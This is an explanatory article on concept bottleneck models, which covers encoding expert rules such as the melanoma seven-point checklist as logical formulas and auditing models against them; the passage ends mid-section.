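# Using concept-based models to test experts' rules and to check concepts against human annotators

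## What is a concept-based model, and why can it be used to test an expert's rule?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first scores its input for concepts, which are properties that people have names for and that can be present or absent, and then makes its prediction from those scores. For example, a concept-based model for detecting melanoma scores a photograph of a mole for concepts such as "blue-white veil" or "irregular streaks", then uses the scores to estimate the probability of melanoma. An ordinary image classifier goes from the pixels to that probability with no step in between that a dermatologist could read.

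Dermatologists, radiologists and birdwatchers already use such concepts, and some have written down how the concepts lead to a label. An expert rule is a statement of how concepts determine a label or constrain each other. The last step of a concept-based model starts from the same concepts as the rule, so one can apply both to the same cases and see where they disagree. The comparison is useful only if the model's value for "blue-white veil" corresponds to what dermatologists mean by the term, and checking this is much of the work.

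Researchers were already using this idea around 2009, in recognisers for faces and animals that predicted attributes first. End-to-end neural networks soon beat these recognisers on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks. *What’s in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on it, including two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the surveyed papers deal only with images.

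### From pixels to a label

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept predictor g takes an input x and returns one number per concept, the concept score, for how strongly that concept is present. The label predictor f takes those scores and returns the label y:

y = f(g(x))

The bottleneck is the requirement that f receives only the scores. To train such a model in its original form, developers need images that each have a known label and a concept label for every concept, which is a judgment of whether the concept is present.

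Melanoma is a good example because dermatologists already have a rule for it that can serve as a CBM's label predictor. They inspect moles through a dermoscope, a lit magnifier, and can score what they see with the seven-point checklist. In the version in *The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection*, three major criteria earn two points each, four minor criteria earn one point each, and a lesion with three or more points counts as melanoma. The table below shows how a CBM that uses the checklist this way would process one invented photograph. The descriptions follow *Cancer Diagnosis Using Deep Learning*, and the scores are made up.

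| Concept | Appearance | Points | Score from g | Points × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | Lines of uneven colour and thickness, asymmetrically spread | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Blue-white veil | Structureless blue blotches with a white haze | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Atypical vessels | Irregular dotted or globular vessels | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Irregular streaks | Radial streaks at the edge of the lesion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
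| Irregular dots and globules | Small spots, uneven in shape, colour and spread | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Irregular pigmentation | Blotches with no regular shape or distribution | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Regression structures | Scar-like, mostly white loss of pigment | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to 2.8, just short of three, so the output is "benign".

Real concept predictors work tolerably well. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained one on Derm7pt, a dataset in which experts labelled these seven criteria, and it reached a mean AUC of 0.849. AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

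In most CBMs, f learns its weights from data, and the last column then serves as the explanation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gives such an explanation for a real melanoma, which the model classified correctly with a confidence of 0.70. Irregular dark blotches contributed +5.0, the absence of uniform light-to-medium brown pigmentation +1.03, and a blue-white veil +0.76. Each contribution is a weight times a score, so a small one can come from a small weight or a low score. One needs both numbers before concluding that the model disagrees with the dermatologists' checklist, where a veil counts twice as much as irregular pigmentation.

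Two datasets that Koh and colleagues used recur throughout this literature. One contains 36,369 knee X-ray observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and a severity grade as the label. The other, known as CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the knee data, the best CBMs had a root-mean-square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the bird data, the best CBM misclassified 19.9% of the test images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Predicting only from named concepts therefore sometimes reduces accuracy, presumably depending on how much of the task the concepts cover.

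### Training the two parts

Developers fit g and f in one of three ways, and the choice matters to anyone who later wants to compare f with a rule. In independent training, g learns from images and concept labels, f learns from concept labels and final labels, and the two parts meet only when the model goes into use. Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f on the scores that g actually produces. Joint training fits both at once by minimising one sum:

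loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j)

L_Y is the error on the label, L_C is the error on each concept c_j, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. When λ is near zero, the result is an ordinary network, and when λ is very large, training is in effect sequential.

Independent training keeps f closest to human usage, because f learns only from human concept labels. The drawback, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains, is that in use f has to work with noisy predicted scores unlike anything in its training data. Sequential training removes this mismatch. Joint training gave the best result on the birds, possibly for the worrying reason that it lets g shift a concept score towards whatever helps predict the label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), jointly trained models predicted the label far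 better than the true concept values allow. This is a sign of leakage, which means that the scores carry information about the label beyond what the concept names express.

If a jointly trained f departs from the checklist, it may be weighing the veil differently than dermatologists do. Or the veil score may contain information about something besides the veil, and the weight may be sensible given that information. An auditor can't tell which explanation is right from the weights alone.

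### Hard scores, soft scores and interventions

The scores in the table are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. A model with hard scores rounds each one to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. Rounding the invented photograph's scores gives 1 for atypical network, 1 for irregular dots and 0 for everything else. The total is then exactly three points, which changes the verdict to melanoma even though the photograph and the weights are the same.

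Dermatologists wrote the checklist for yes-or-no answers, so anyone testing a soft-scored model against it has to decide how to treat a score of 0.6 for irregular dots before counting violations. Knab and colleagues point out that a score near zero can mean weak evidence that the concept is present, positive evidence that it is absent, or that nobody can tell from that part of the image. This ambiguity affects any rule that contains a "not".

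An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a person's value and recomputes the label. Suppose a dermatologist looks at the invented lesion and sees a blue-white veil that g missed. She changes the veil score from 0.1 to 1. With a linear label predictor the total moves by the weight times the correction:

change = w_j · (c_j − ĉ_j) = 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8

Here ĉ_j is the predicted score and c_j is her value. The total rises from 2.8 to 4.6 and the output becomes "melanoma", without retraining. If f is not linear, the effect of the same correction depends on the other six scores, and finding it requires running f again.

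Setting a concept by hand is harder in some models. Many classifiers pass f a logit, the unbounded number that a squashing function would turn into a probability, and no logit corresponds to a plain "yes". In the bird task, Koh and colleagues therefore set the logit to its 95th percentile over the training data when the concept was present and to its 5th percentile when it was absent. They call this choice ad hoc and suspect that it weakened the interventions.

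People can use interventions to fix a model's mistakes. In simulations on the knee data, correcting just two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to 0.3. Interventions can also help test a rule. Holding six scores fixed while switching the seventh on and off shows how f's prediction depends on that concept, and one can compare the result with the rule. The result describes the model rather than the disease. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of knee swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling score could improve the prediction, but making a patient's knee swell would not affect the arthritis.

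### Vectors, directions and side channels

Not every concept-based model squeezes each concept into one number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept two vectors computed from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture:

ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

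If p is 0.1 and an expert knows that the concept is present, she sets p to 1, and the mixture 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻ becomes c⁺. The method makes such changes at random during training so that f learns to respond to them. The vectors can hold more information than the probabilities, which helps accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. But this also makes a rule harder to test, because f no longer works from seven readable numbers. Two lesions with identical probabilities can have different vectors and get different labels, and a checklist can't explain the difference.

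Researchers can also look for concepts in a network that was trained without them. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected images that show a concept and random images for contrast, recorded one layer's activations for both sets, and trained a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images, represents the concept. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) built a full CBM from such directions by projecting each image's activations onto them and training a sparse linear label predictor on the results.

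The skin-lesion model needed eight concepts and 50 pairs of images per concept, and the AUC fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. The learned weights also looked medically sensible. Blue-white veil, atypical pigment network and irregular streaks pointed to malignancy, and regular streaks pointed to a benign lesion.

That is encouraging, with two reservations. First, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), a concept's direction depends on which random images were used as contrast, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that directions can be inconsistent from layer to layer, entangled with other concepts, and sensitive to where in the image the concept appears. Second, interventions are difficult because, as Koh and colleagues note, even when a combination of neurons predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only that concept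 changes.

The other reservation applies when eight concepts are too few. On a second skin dataset, the AUC dropped from 0.821 to 0.736, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised it to 0.801 by adding a second predictor that works directly from the network's activations. This predictor is a side channel, an extra path from input to label that bypasses the named concepts. In a model with a side channel, the concept-based part can match the checklist perfectly even when evidence outside the named concepts determines the prediction.

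### What a concept means, and how a model detects it

Knab and colleagues distinguish concept semantics from concept grounding, which earlier work tended to conflate. Concept semantics covers which concepts a model uses and what they mean. Concept grounding covers how the model connects those meanings to patterns in the data. In the strict sense, a score is grounded when it depends on the evidence a person would use to judge the concept. A committee of dermatologists can settle the semantics by agreeing on definitions, but grounding depends on training and can go wrong however good the definitions are. Knab and colleagues also split the concept predictor into an image encoder and a mapping from the encoding to concept scores; the letter g covers both.

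Rahman and colleagues tested their concept predictor on 200 images that experts at another centre had labelled, and it detected some concepts much better than others. It detected streaks, regression structures and veil well, with AUCs from 0.84 to 0.92. Its AUC for distinguishing atypical from typical pigment network was 0.58, barely better than guessing. Experts at both centres use the same term, but perhaps they apply it differently. The AUC doesn't show whether the low score comes from that difference or from a failure of the predictor.

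Some developers choose the concepts first and then train a model to detect them. Others let an algorithm find recurring patterns and name them afterwards. Testing an expert's rule more or less requires the first approach, because the rule already names its concepts. A pattern that someone later named "veil" might be usable in the checklist, but the name would be a guess that needed its own test.

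### Three questions for an audit

Knab and colleagues count easier debugging among the main attractions of CBMs, because when the label is wrong, one can check whether g detected the concepts badly or f predicted the wrong label from good ones. An expert's rule, r, is another possible source of error, so an audit has to check g, f and r.

- Does the model follow the rule? This compares f with r on the same concept scores.
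- Is the rule right? This compares r, applied to concept labels from people, with the true label. It needs no model at all.
- Do the concepts mean what people mean? This compares g(x) with human judgments, and with the evidence behind them. It needs no rule.

A lesion with a blue-white veil, irregular dots and no other feature from the checklist scores three points, so the rule classifies it as melanoma.

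In one possible case, the biopsy confirms melanoma, and g gives both concepts a score of 1 based on the right parts of the image. But many benign moles in the training data had irregular dots, so f learned a weight of 0.4 for them instead of 1. The total is 2.4, so the model outputs "benign". The rule and the concepts are sound, but the model did not follow the rule.

If f uses the checklist's own weights with the same sound scores, but the biopsy is benign, the model has raised a false alarm by following the rule. Changing g or f can't correct this error unless the change makes the model break the rule. One false alarm is little evidence against a checklist, which has to trade false alarms against missed cancers, but errors can also be concentrated in a recognisable group of patients. In *Dermoscopy of Small Diameter Melanomas with the Diagnostic Feasibility of Selected Algorithms*, a revised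 version of the checklist caught 98.31% of melanomas larger than 5 mm but only 60% of the smaller ones. The same paper cites an earlier study in which 22 of 24 melanomas under 5 mm reached three points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Both studies included few small melanomas, with about 50 in the larger sample.

Testing an expert's rule is informative for moles because a biopsy determines the diagnosis independently of the checklist. It is much less informative for knee X-rays because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade, so a rule that agrees with the grade may only describe how radiologists grade.

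In the last version, both scores are correctly 1, the total is three, and the biopsy confirms the output of "melanoma". However, the veil score is responding to blue ink, because the clinic circles suspicious moles in blue pen before photographing them, as did the clinics that supplied the training images. You can't tell this from the numbers for this lesion. Somebody would have to photograph the lesion before it was marked and see the veil score drop even though the veil was still there. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which surgical skin markings raised the melanoma scores of a certified network and cut its specificity, the share of benign lesions that it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. That network was an ordinary classifier, but a concept predictor learns from the same kind of photographs.

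The ink also makes the answers to the other two questions unreliable. A label predictor that gives the "veil" two points is then applying a rule about pen marks. Because human concept labels are expensive, an auditor may test the checklist on the model's concept scores instead, and will then mistake the pen marks' predictive value for the veil's.

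## How is an expert's rule written so that a model can obey it or be tested against it?

To compare a rule with a model or with biopsy results, an auditor needs a version that a computer can apply to any set of concept values. Researchers have worked for decades on writing clinical guidelines this way. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) traces the effort back to Arden Syntax and PROforma, two early frameworks that ran clinical decision rules on structured patient data. The notation differs between systems, but in each one somebody has to translate the written rule into a logical formula.

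### From a sentence to a formula

A formula joins statements that are each true or false. The usual symbols are ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "if and only if". The seven-point checklist looks like arithmetic, but with yes-or-no concepts it is also a formula:

melanoma ↔ (at least 2 major criteria) ∨ (at least 1 major ∧ at least 1 minor) ∨ (at least 3 minor)

Seven yes-or-no criteria have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A lesion scores below three points only if it meets no criteria, one criterion, or two minor criteria, which accounts for 14 combinations. The checklist classifies the other 114 as melanoma.

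Experts usually state rules with "if", and it is easy to point the arrow the wrong way when writing them as formulas. The formula "veil → melanoma" means the same as "¬veil ∨ melanoma", so a benign lesion with a veil violates it, but a melanoma without a veil does not. A dermatologist who means that melanomas always have a veil needs "melanoma → veil". One who means both needs "veil ↔ melanoma", which is a stronger claim than either.

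Alternatives are simple to write. In *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, Konstantinov and Utkin (2024) give a rule for the CUB birds in which a red-headed woodpecker's bill may be "dagger or all-purpose", and they write this as an ∨ inside the if-part. Negation takes more care. Konstantinov and Utkin let a concept have several values and replace "not" with a list of the remaining ones. If a lung nodule's contour can be smooth, grainy or spiky, "not grainy" becomes "smooth ∨ spiky". This works only if every nodule has exactly one of the listed values, so the formula can't represent a nodule with a fourth kind of contour.

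Rules can also relate concepts to each other without mentioning a label. A pigment network can't be both typical and atypical, which is written ¬(typical ∧ atypical). The rule that every top is a piece of clothing is written top → clothing. Experts rarely bother to state such rules, but a computer has to be given them explicitly.

### What gets lost in transcription

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes guidelines that consist largely of if-then recommendations in ordinary English. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model Using Large Language Models*, had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, convert the guidelines for pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules. The model first listed the medical terms, then defined the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. One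 recommendation, in the notation used here, came out as:

age ≥ 60 ∧ weight loss ∧ (diarrhoea ∨ back pain ∨ … ∨ new-onset diabetes) → consider an urgent CT scan

A recommendation not to do something becomes a constraint, a combination of facts that must not occur together.

Three clinicians compared each rule with its source text. The lung cancer guidelines produced 56 rules, whose average accuracy in the clinicians' judgment was 54.8%. A simpler method that wrote the rules in a single step scored 58.2%, a difference well within random variation. Accuracy was higher for the pancreatic guidelines, which are more uniform and supplied the examples in the prompt. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between annotators beyond chance, was 0.716 among the clinicians for both cancers. This is respectable agreement, but experts still sometimes disagree about whether a formula matches its source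 sentence.

Most errors were omissions. The model dropped qualifiers such as "urgent", or wrote that a patient needs surveillance without specifying what for. It also lost the order of steps. For example, it consistently failed to represent the draining as a separate action in "offer a pancreatic protocol CT scan before draining the bile duct". The model produced no rule for some statements because they aren't about patients, such as the statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scan. It rarely invented content, doing so in one of the 40 pancreatic rules.

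Leaving out part of a rule can bias a later test in either direction. If the if-part is missing a condition, the rule will apply to patients the expert didn't mean it to cover and look worse than it is. Dropping "urgent" from the then-part makes the rule too easy to satisfy, because a scan three months later counts as compliance.

People make such mistakes too. One worked example in the prompt changes "aged 60 and over" to "X > 60", which excludes everyone who is exactly 60, and "weight loss" to "unexplained weight loss". The generated version of this rule that Gupta and colleagues print has the right threshold, so the model apparently didn't copy that error from the prompt.

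A rule can also give the wrong result when a fact is missing from the record. The guidelines recommend a particular CT scan for people with pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. Gupta and colleagues used a language that treats any missing fact as false, so the rule also recommends the scan for a patient whose doctor forgot to record the jaundice. They conclude that a real deployment would have to distinguish absent, unknown and explicitly denied findings. A concept score near zero is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that the concept is absent or that its presence is unknown.

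They also ran the pancreatic rules on 20 short patient descriptions written by oncologists. Of the program's recommendations, 89% were right, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have made. The failures came mostly from errors in extracting the patients' facts and only occasionally from the rules. The 20 patients triggered only about 64% of the rules, so the rest were not tested.

### Checking a rule set before looking at any data

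Two correctly transcribed rules can still contradict each other. Suppose a dermatologist offers these two, invented for illustration:

- A: if there is a blue-white veil, the lesion is melanoma.
- B: if there is no atypical network and there are no irregular streaks, the lesion is benign.

Both sound reasonable. The three concepts have eight combinations, and one can simply go through them all.

| Combinations | How many | Rule A | Rule B |
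|---|---|---|---|
| Veil, with network, streaks or both | 3 | melanoma | does not apply |
| Veil alone | 1 | melanoma | benign |
| None of the three | 1 | does not apply | benign |
| No veil, but network, streaks or both | 3 | does not apply | does not apply |

A lesion with only a veil falls under both rules and gets two diagnoses. Whatever the biopsy shows, one of the rules is wrong about that lesion, so the dermatologist has to add an exception or decide which rule takes precedence. The last row is a gap, because neither rule applies to those lesions. A gap may be harmless if the expert only meant to cover the clear cases, or if the combination cannot occur. It becomes a problem when someone reports that a model "never violated the rules" on a test set made up mostly of lesions that neither rule covers.

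Listing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since the 112 attributes of the CUB birds have about 5 × 10³³ combinations. For larger rule sets, one can use a solver, a program that searches for a combination satisfying given formulas without listing them all. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) applies the solver Z3 to guidelines for patients with several diseases, where recommendations for one disease can conflict with those for another. Its benchmark contains 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 conflict, 69 are redundant and 60 are neither.

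A solver can give a wrong answer if the formulas it receives are wrong. In the same work, an expert audited 565 rules that language models had translated from guideline text, and 80.1% matched the source exactly. If errors occur independently, both rules in a pair are right only about 64% of the time. A reported conflict may therefore come from a translation error, so it is worth rereading the two original sentences before reporting a contradiction to the guideline committee.

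### Giving forbidden combinations zero probability

Once a rule set is consistent, developers can build it into a model. A common method adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the model breaks a rule. This discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, as Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko (2024) point out in *FI-CBL*. Konstantinov and Utkin developed a method that makes violations impossible.

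They illustrate it with two species of bird, two head colours and three bill shapes, which makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. A network looks at a photograph and gives each combination a probability, π₁ to π₁₂. The expert's rule is that a bird with a red head and a dagger or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. As a formula:

(red head ∧ (dagger ∨ all-purpose)) → red-headed woodpecker

This is the same as "red-headed woodpecker ∨ green head ∨ chisel bill". Only two combinations make all three parts false.

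| Species and head | Chisel bill | Dagger bill | All-purpose bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-headed woodpecker, red head | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ |
| Red-headed woodpecker, green head | π₄ | π₅ | π₆ |
| European green woodpecker, red head | π₇ | **π₈ = 0** | **π₉ = 0** |
| European green woodpecker, green head | π₁₀ | π₁₁ | π₁₂ |

The second row shows how little a one-way rule forbids. The expert's sentence allows a red-headed woodpecker with a green head, even though such a bird is absurd.

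Konstantinov and Utkin collect the permissions in a list u, with a 1 for each allowed combination and a 0 for each forbidden one. The whole rule then becomes a single linear equation:

uᵀπ = π₁ + π₂ + … + π₇ + π₁₀ + π₁₁ + π₁₂ = 1

Since all twelve probabilities also add up to 1, π₈ and π₉ must be zero. The simplest way to enforce this is to have the network produce all twelve, set these two to zero, and divide the others by their sum.

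Suppose that for some photograph the network gives 0.6 to π₈, 0.2 to π₇, and 0.1 each to π₂ and π₁₁ (the numbers are made up). The most probable combination, π₈, is a green woodpecker with a red head and a dagger bill, which the rule forbids. Removing π₈ leaves a total of 0.4, and dividing by 0.4 gives π₇ = 0.5 and π₂ = π₁₁ = 0.25. The probability of a green woodpecker drops from 0.9 to 0.75, as one would expect from a rule about species. But the rule also changes the model's predictions about the bird's visible features, even though the photograph is the same. The probability of a red head drops from 0.9 to 0.75, and that of a dagger bill from 0.8 to 0.5.

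Under this method, contradictory rules can force a model to predict concepts incorrectly. If developers enforced both of the dermatologist's rules above, a lesion with only a veil could be neither melanoma nor benign, so all its probabilities would be zero. To avoid this, the model would have to wrongly predict that the veil is absent or that a network or streaks are present.

### The polytope of allowed distributions

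Users mostly want a separate probability, called a marginal, for each concept and species. The bird example has seven marginals, two for the species, two for the head and three for the bill. Each allowed combination is a point with seven coordinates, all 0 or 1. The first is (1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0), for red-headed woodpecker, red head and chisel bill. Every set of marginals that the rule permits is a weighted average of the ten allowed points. These averages fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the ten points. If a network outputs ten weights that add up to 1, the resulting marginals always lie in the polytope and so can't break the rule.

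One can also describe the polytope by its faces. Because at least one part of the "or" formula must be true, the three marginals must satisfy

p(red-headed woodpecker) + p(green head) + p(chisel bill) ≥ 1

In the made-up photograph, the correction raises the sum from 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4 to 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. Faces are useful when there are too many corners to store.

For several rules, Konstantinov and Utkin write one such inequality per "or" clause and require all of them. A broken inequality proves that the model has broken a rule, but a model can satisfy every inequality without obeying the rules. For example, if three yes-or-no concepts each have a probability of 0.5 and the rules are a ∨ b, b ∨ c and a ∨ c, every inequality holds, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But any allowed combination has at least two of the three concepts present, so the probabilities must add up to at least 2. Here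 they add up to 1.5, so no distribution that obeys the rules has these marginals. The version that works from the corners doesn't have this problem.

In their experiment with handwritten digits, Konstantinov and Utkin coloured 5,000 digits white or blue and assigned one label to odd blue and even white digits and another label to the rest. They gave this rule to one model and withheld it from two others. The model with the rule did consistently better when few of the images had labels, but the three were about equal when half of them did. The rule therefore made up for missing labels, which is valuable when annotation is expensive. However, it was exactly the rule that had generated the labels, and a dermatologist cannot supply a rule that exact.

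### Combining rules with counts

FI-CBL, the method of Utkin and colleagues, avoids a neural network for most of the work and relies on counting. It cuts each training image into patches, compresses each patch into a short list of numbers, and groups similar patches into clusters. Then it counts how often patches from images with a given concept value fall into each cluster. Bayes' rule turns the counts around:

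p(value | cluster) = p(cluster | value) × p(value) / p(cluster)

The worked example has ten lung images of four patches each, six malignant and four benign. Seven of the 24 patches from malignant images fall into a cluster of spiky or necrotic nodules, and none of the patches from benign images do. A patch in this cluster therefore comes from a malignant image with probability (7/24 × 6/10) / (7/40) = 1. For a new image, the method multiplies the probabilities of its patches. It gives an image with two background patches and two patches from a cluster of homogeneous nodules a 0.968 probability of being benign.

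An expert now adds the rule that nodules with a grainy contour are malignant. FI-CBL recomputes its probabilities on the condition that the rule holds. Two of the ten images show benign nodules with a grainy contour, so they are excluded. Six of the remaining eight are malignant, so the prior probability of malignancy rises from 0.6 to 6/8 = 0.75. Utkin and colleagues report 0.818 because their formula multiplies by the share of malignant images twice. They update the cluster probabilities in a similar way. They also allow an expert to be less than certain. If a rule has a probability of 0.9, combinations that satisfy it get a weight of 0.9 and the others get 0.1. By plain conditioning, the prior would then be 0.73, because the two images that break the rule would still count slightly.

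Utkin and colleagues also tested whether a true rule can make up for wrong labels. In one experiment, each image contained four digits, the label was the largest digit, and the rule was that an image containing a 9 has the label 9. They corrupted a growing share of the labels that satisfied the rule, and performance fell quickly without the rule but slowly with it.

In another, the images were single digits, and the label was 1 for the digits 1, 3, 6 and 8 and 0 for the others. The concepts included whether the digit is odd and whether it is below five. A rule that covered only odd digits below five helped when fewer labels were corrupted, but once the share of corrupted labels passed about 0.16, results got worse with or without the rule.

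Then they flipped half of all the labels, which left nothing to learn from, so most predictions were near 0.5. The same partial rule settled only the cases it covered, the digits 1 and 3. Adding a rule that even digits below five have the label 0 settled many more. A two-way rule covering all ten digits left the least uncertainty. A rule appears to help in proportion to how many cases it decides, so it is worth counting the cases it leaves undecided before expecting much from it.

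FI-CBL beat a concept bottleneck model on two datasets when there were fewer than about 4,000 or 5,000 training images, but on images of single digits the bottleneck model was usually better even with little data.

### Wiring relations into the architecture

Experts often know which concepts matter for a label but cannot give an exact rule. CREAM, which Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, lets them build this knowledge into a model. The expert draws a graph with arrows between concepts and from concepts to labels. A table of ones and zeros records which arrows exist, and the network removes every connection marked with a zero. In a model for photographs of clothing, for example, "clothes" can influence "tops", and "tops" can influence the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". No other concept can affect these labels directly.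 For concepts that exclude each other, such as the eleven tail colours in CUB, CREAM makes the scores add up to 1.

If the expert draws an arrow from veil to melanoma, the model can still learn that a veil counts twice as much as irregular streaks, half as much, or even as evidence against melanoma. An auditor can compare these learned weights with the checklist. But if the expert leaves out an arrow, the model has no connection from that concept to the label, so it can't show whether the expert was right to leave it out.

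The graph may also lack concepts that the task requires. For example, knowing that a garment is a top isn't enough to tell whether it is a shirt or a pullover. CREAM therefore splits the image features in two, sends one part through the concepts, and can send the rest straight to the label predictor as a side channel. It regularises the side channel by dropping it at random during training, so that the predictor learns to use the concepts alone where they suffice. Kalampalikis and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the predictions rely on the concepts versus the side channel, which an auditor would want to see first.

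The side channel makes leakage harder to detect. Without one, auditors can recognise leakage when a model is more accurate than the true concept values allow. For example, if a model's only concept is "top" and it still distinguishes shirts from pullovers, its concept scores are carrying extra information. A side channel is meant to supply such information, so when a model has one, the excess accuracy no longer shows whether the concept scores are leaking as well.

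Building the expert's graph into a model can also make its concept predictions less accurate, as happened on CUB. Kalampalikis and colleagues warn that the encoded knowledge has to reflect the true dependencies.

### Enforcing a rule and testing it

In an artificial test, Konstantinov and Utkin trained a model on concept labels and a rule, without any target labels. The model reconstructed the target labels well because the rule was correct. It would have obeyed the opposite rule just as perfectly. A model forced to obey a rule therefore can't provide evidence that the rule is true, and finding zero violations only confirms that the software works.

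Enforcing a rule also changes the model's concept scores, so they are not neutral evidence for testing it. In the bird example, enforcing the rule made the red head and the dagger bill less probable, which removed the observations that contradicted it. An auditor who then checked the rule against those scores would find that it fits. Checking the scores against people's judgments helps. High accuracy on the label doesn't, because a model can obey the rule and predict well while its concepts mean something other than intended, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

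If developers trained the network without the rule and added the correction afterwards, they can recover the evidence from the network's uncorrected probabilities, such as the 0.6 that the made-up photograph had on a forbidden combination. If the correction was in place during training, the forbidden probabilities cancel out when the others are rescaled, so the training loss doesn't depend on them and they can take any value.

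Comparing models with and without the rule is more informative if the test labels come from an independent source, such as a biopsy. If enforcing the rule makes predictions worse on the cases it covers, there is an error in the rule, its transcription or the concepts. Kalampalikis and colleagues likewise suggest that a poor fit can reveal a mismatch between the data and the expert's knowledge. An improvement is harder to interpret, because a roughly correct rule can predict better than a model trained on too few examples.

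It is safest to keep the rule out of at least one model and all of the test data. In FI-CBL's lung example, the only cases that contradicted the expert were two benign nodules with a grainy contour. Utkin and colleagues describe such images as inadmissible for estimating the diagnosis, but someone testing the rule would want to look at these two first.

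## How can one test whether a trained model follows the expert's rule?

A model may learn an expert's rule from the data even when developers leave the rule out of training, so they need a way to check. In a concept bottleneck model, an auditor can examine the label predictor f directly. An ordinary network has no such part, so the auditor can either measure how its output responds to a concept, or write the rule as a formal statement and search for inputs on which the network breaks it. All of these methods rely on concept scores, and wrong scores can lead the auditor to see a violation where there is none or miss a real one.

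### Reading a rule off the weights

Linear label predictors are the easiest to read. All seven criteria on the melanoma checklist count towards melanoma, so a negative weight for the blue-white veil would contradict the checklist. The sizes of the weights are harder to judge, because different weights can produce identical diagnoses. Suppose f gives each major criterion 1.5 points instead of 2, keeps 1 point for each minor one, and lowers the threshold from 3 to 2.5. One major criterion or two minor ones still fall below the threshold, and one of each still reaches it. With hard scores, this model agrees with the checklist on all 128 combinations. With a suitable threshold, a major criterion can have between one and three times the weight of a minor one without changing any diagnosis.

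Comparing diagnoses is therefore safer than comparing weights. With seven yes-or-no concepts, an auditor can feed f all 128 combinations and list the ones where its diagnosis differs from the checklist's. This works for any label predictor, linear or not. The test may be a little too strict, since some combinations never occur in patients and f could not have learned them. With many more concepts, the auditor can test only a sample of the combinations. With soft scores, agreement on all the yes-or-no combinations does not guarantee agreement on the values in between.

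A linear label predictor can't represent some rules. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) compared label predictors on pairs of handwritten digits, where the concepts were the two digits and the label was their sum. A model with a linear label predictor got none of the pairs right, while one with a small neural network instead got 97.4%. A yes-or-no output for "the sum is 8" has to accept 0 + 8 and 1 + 7 and reject 0 + 7 and 1 + 8. A linear predictor scores each pair by adding one weight per digit, so the two pairs it should accept have the same combined score as the two it should reject. At least one of the four pairs must therefore fall on the wrong side of the threshold. If a concept matters only in combination with another, as it does here, an expert shouldn't expect to find her rule in linear weights.

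A decision tree can represent addition, and each path through it is a readable "and" rule. Trees got 96.7% of the digit pairs right. But on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces whose concepts don't cover everything the labels depend on, a tree reached 49.6% and an ordinary network 65.3%. Another design, the Deep Concept Reasoner, generates a separate logical rule for each input, so an auditor who reads the rule for one face can't infer from it which rule the model will generate for the next.

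### A rulebook that can be checked in advance

Debot and colleagues' own method, concept-based memory reasoning (CMR), keeps all its rules in one place. The model learns a small rulebook along with its other parts. Each rule gives every concept one of three roles: the concept must be present, must be absent, or is irrelevant. For a new image, g scores the concepts, a second network called the selector looks at the image and spreads its probability over the rules, and the program evaluates each rule on the concept scores:

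p(y | x) = Σ_j p(rule j | x) · Π_i q_ij

Here q_ij is the probability of concept i if rule j requires it, one minus that probability if rule j forbids it, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant to rule j.

Suppose a melanoma model learned only two rules, one requiring an atypical network and the other requiring an atypical network and no regular streaks. Its whole behaviour then fits into one formula, where s₁ and s₂ record which rule the selector picked:

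melanoma ↔ (s₁ ∧ network) ∨ (s₂ ∧ network ∧ ¬regular streaks)

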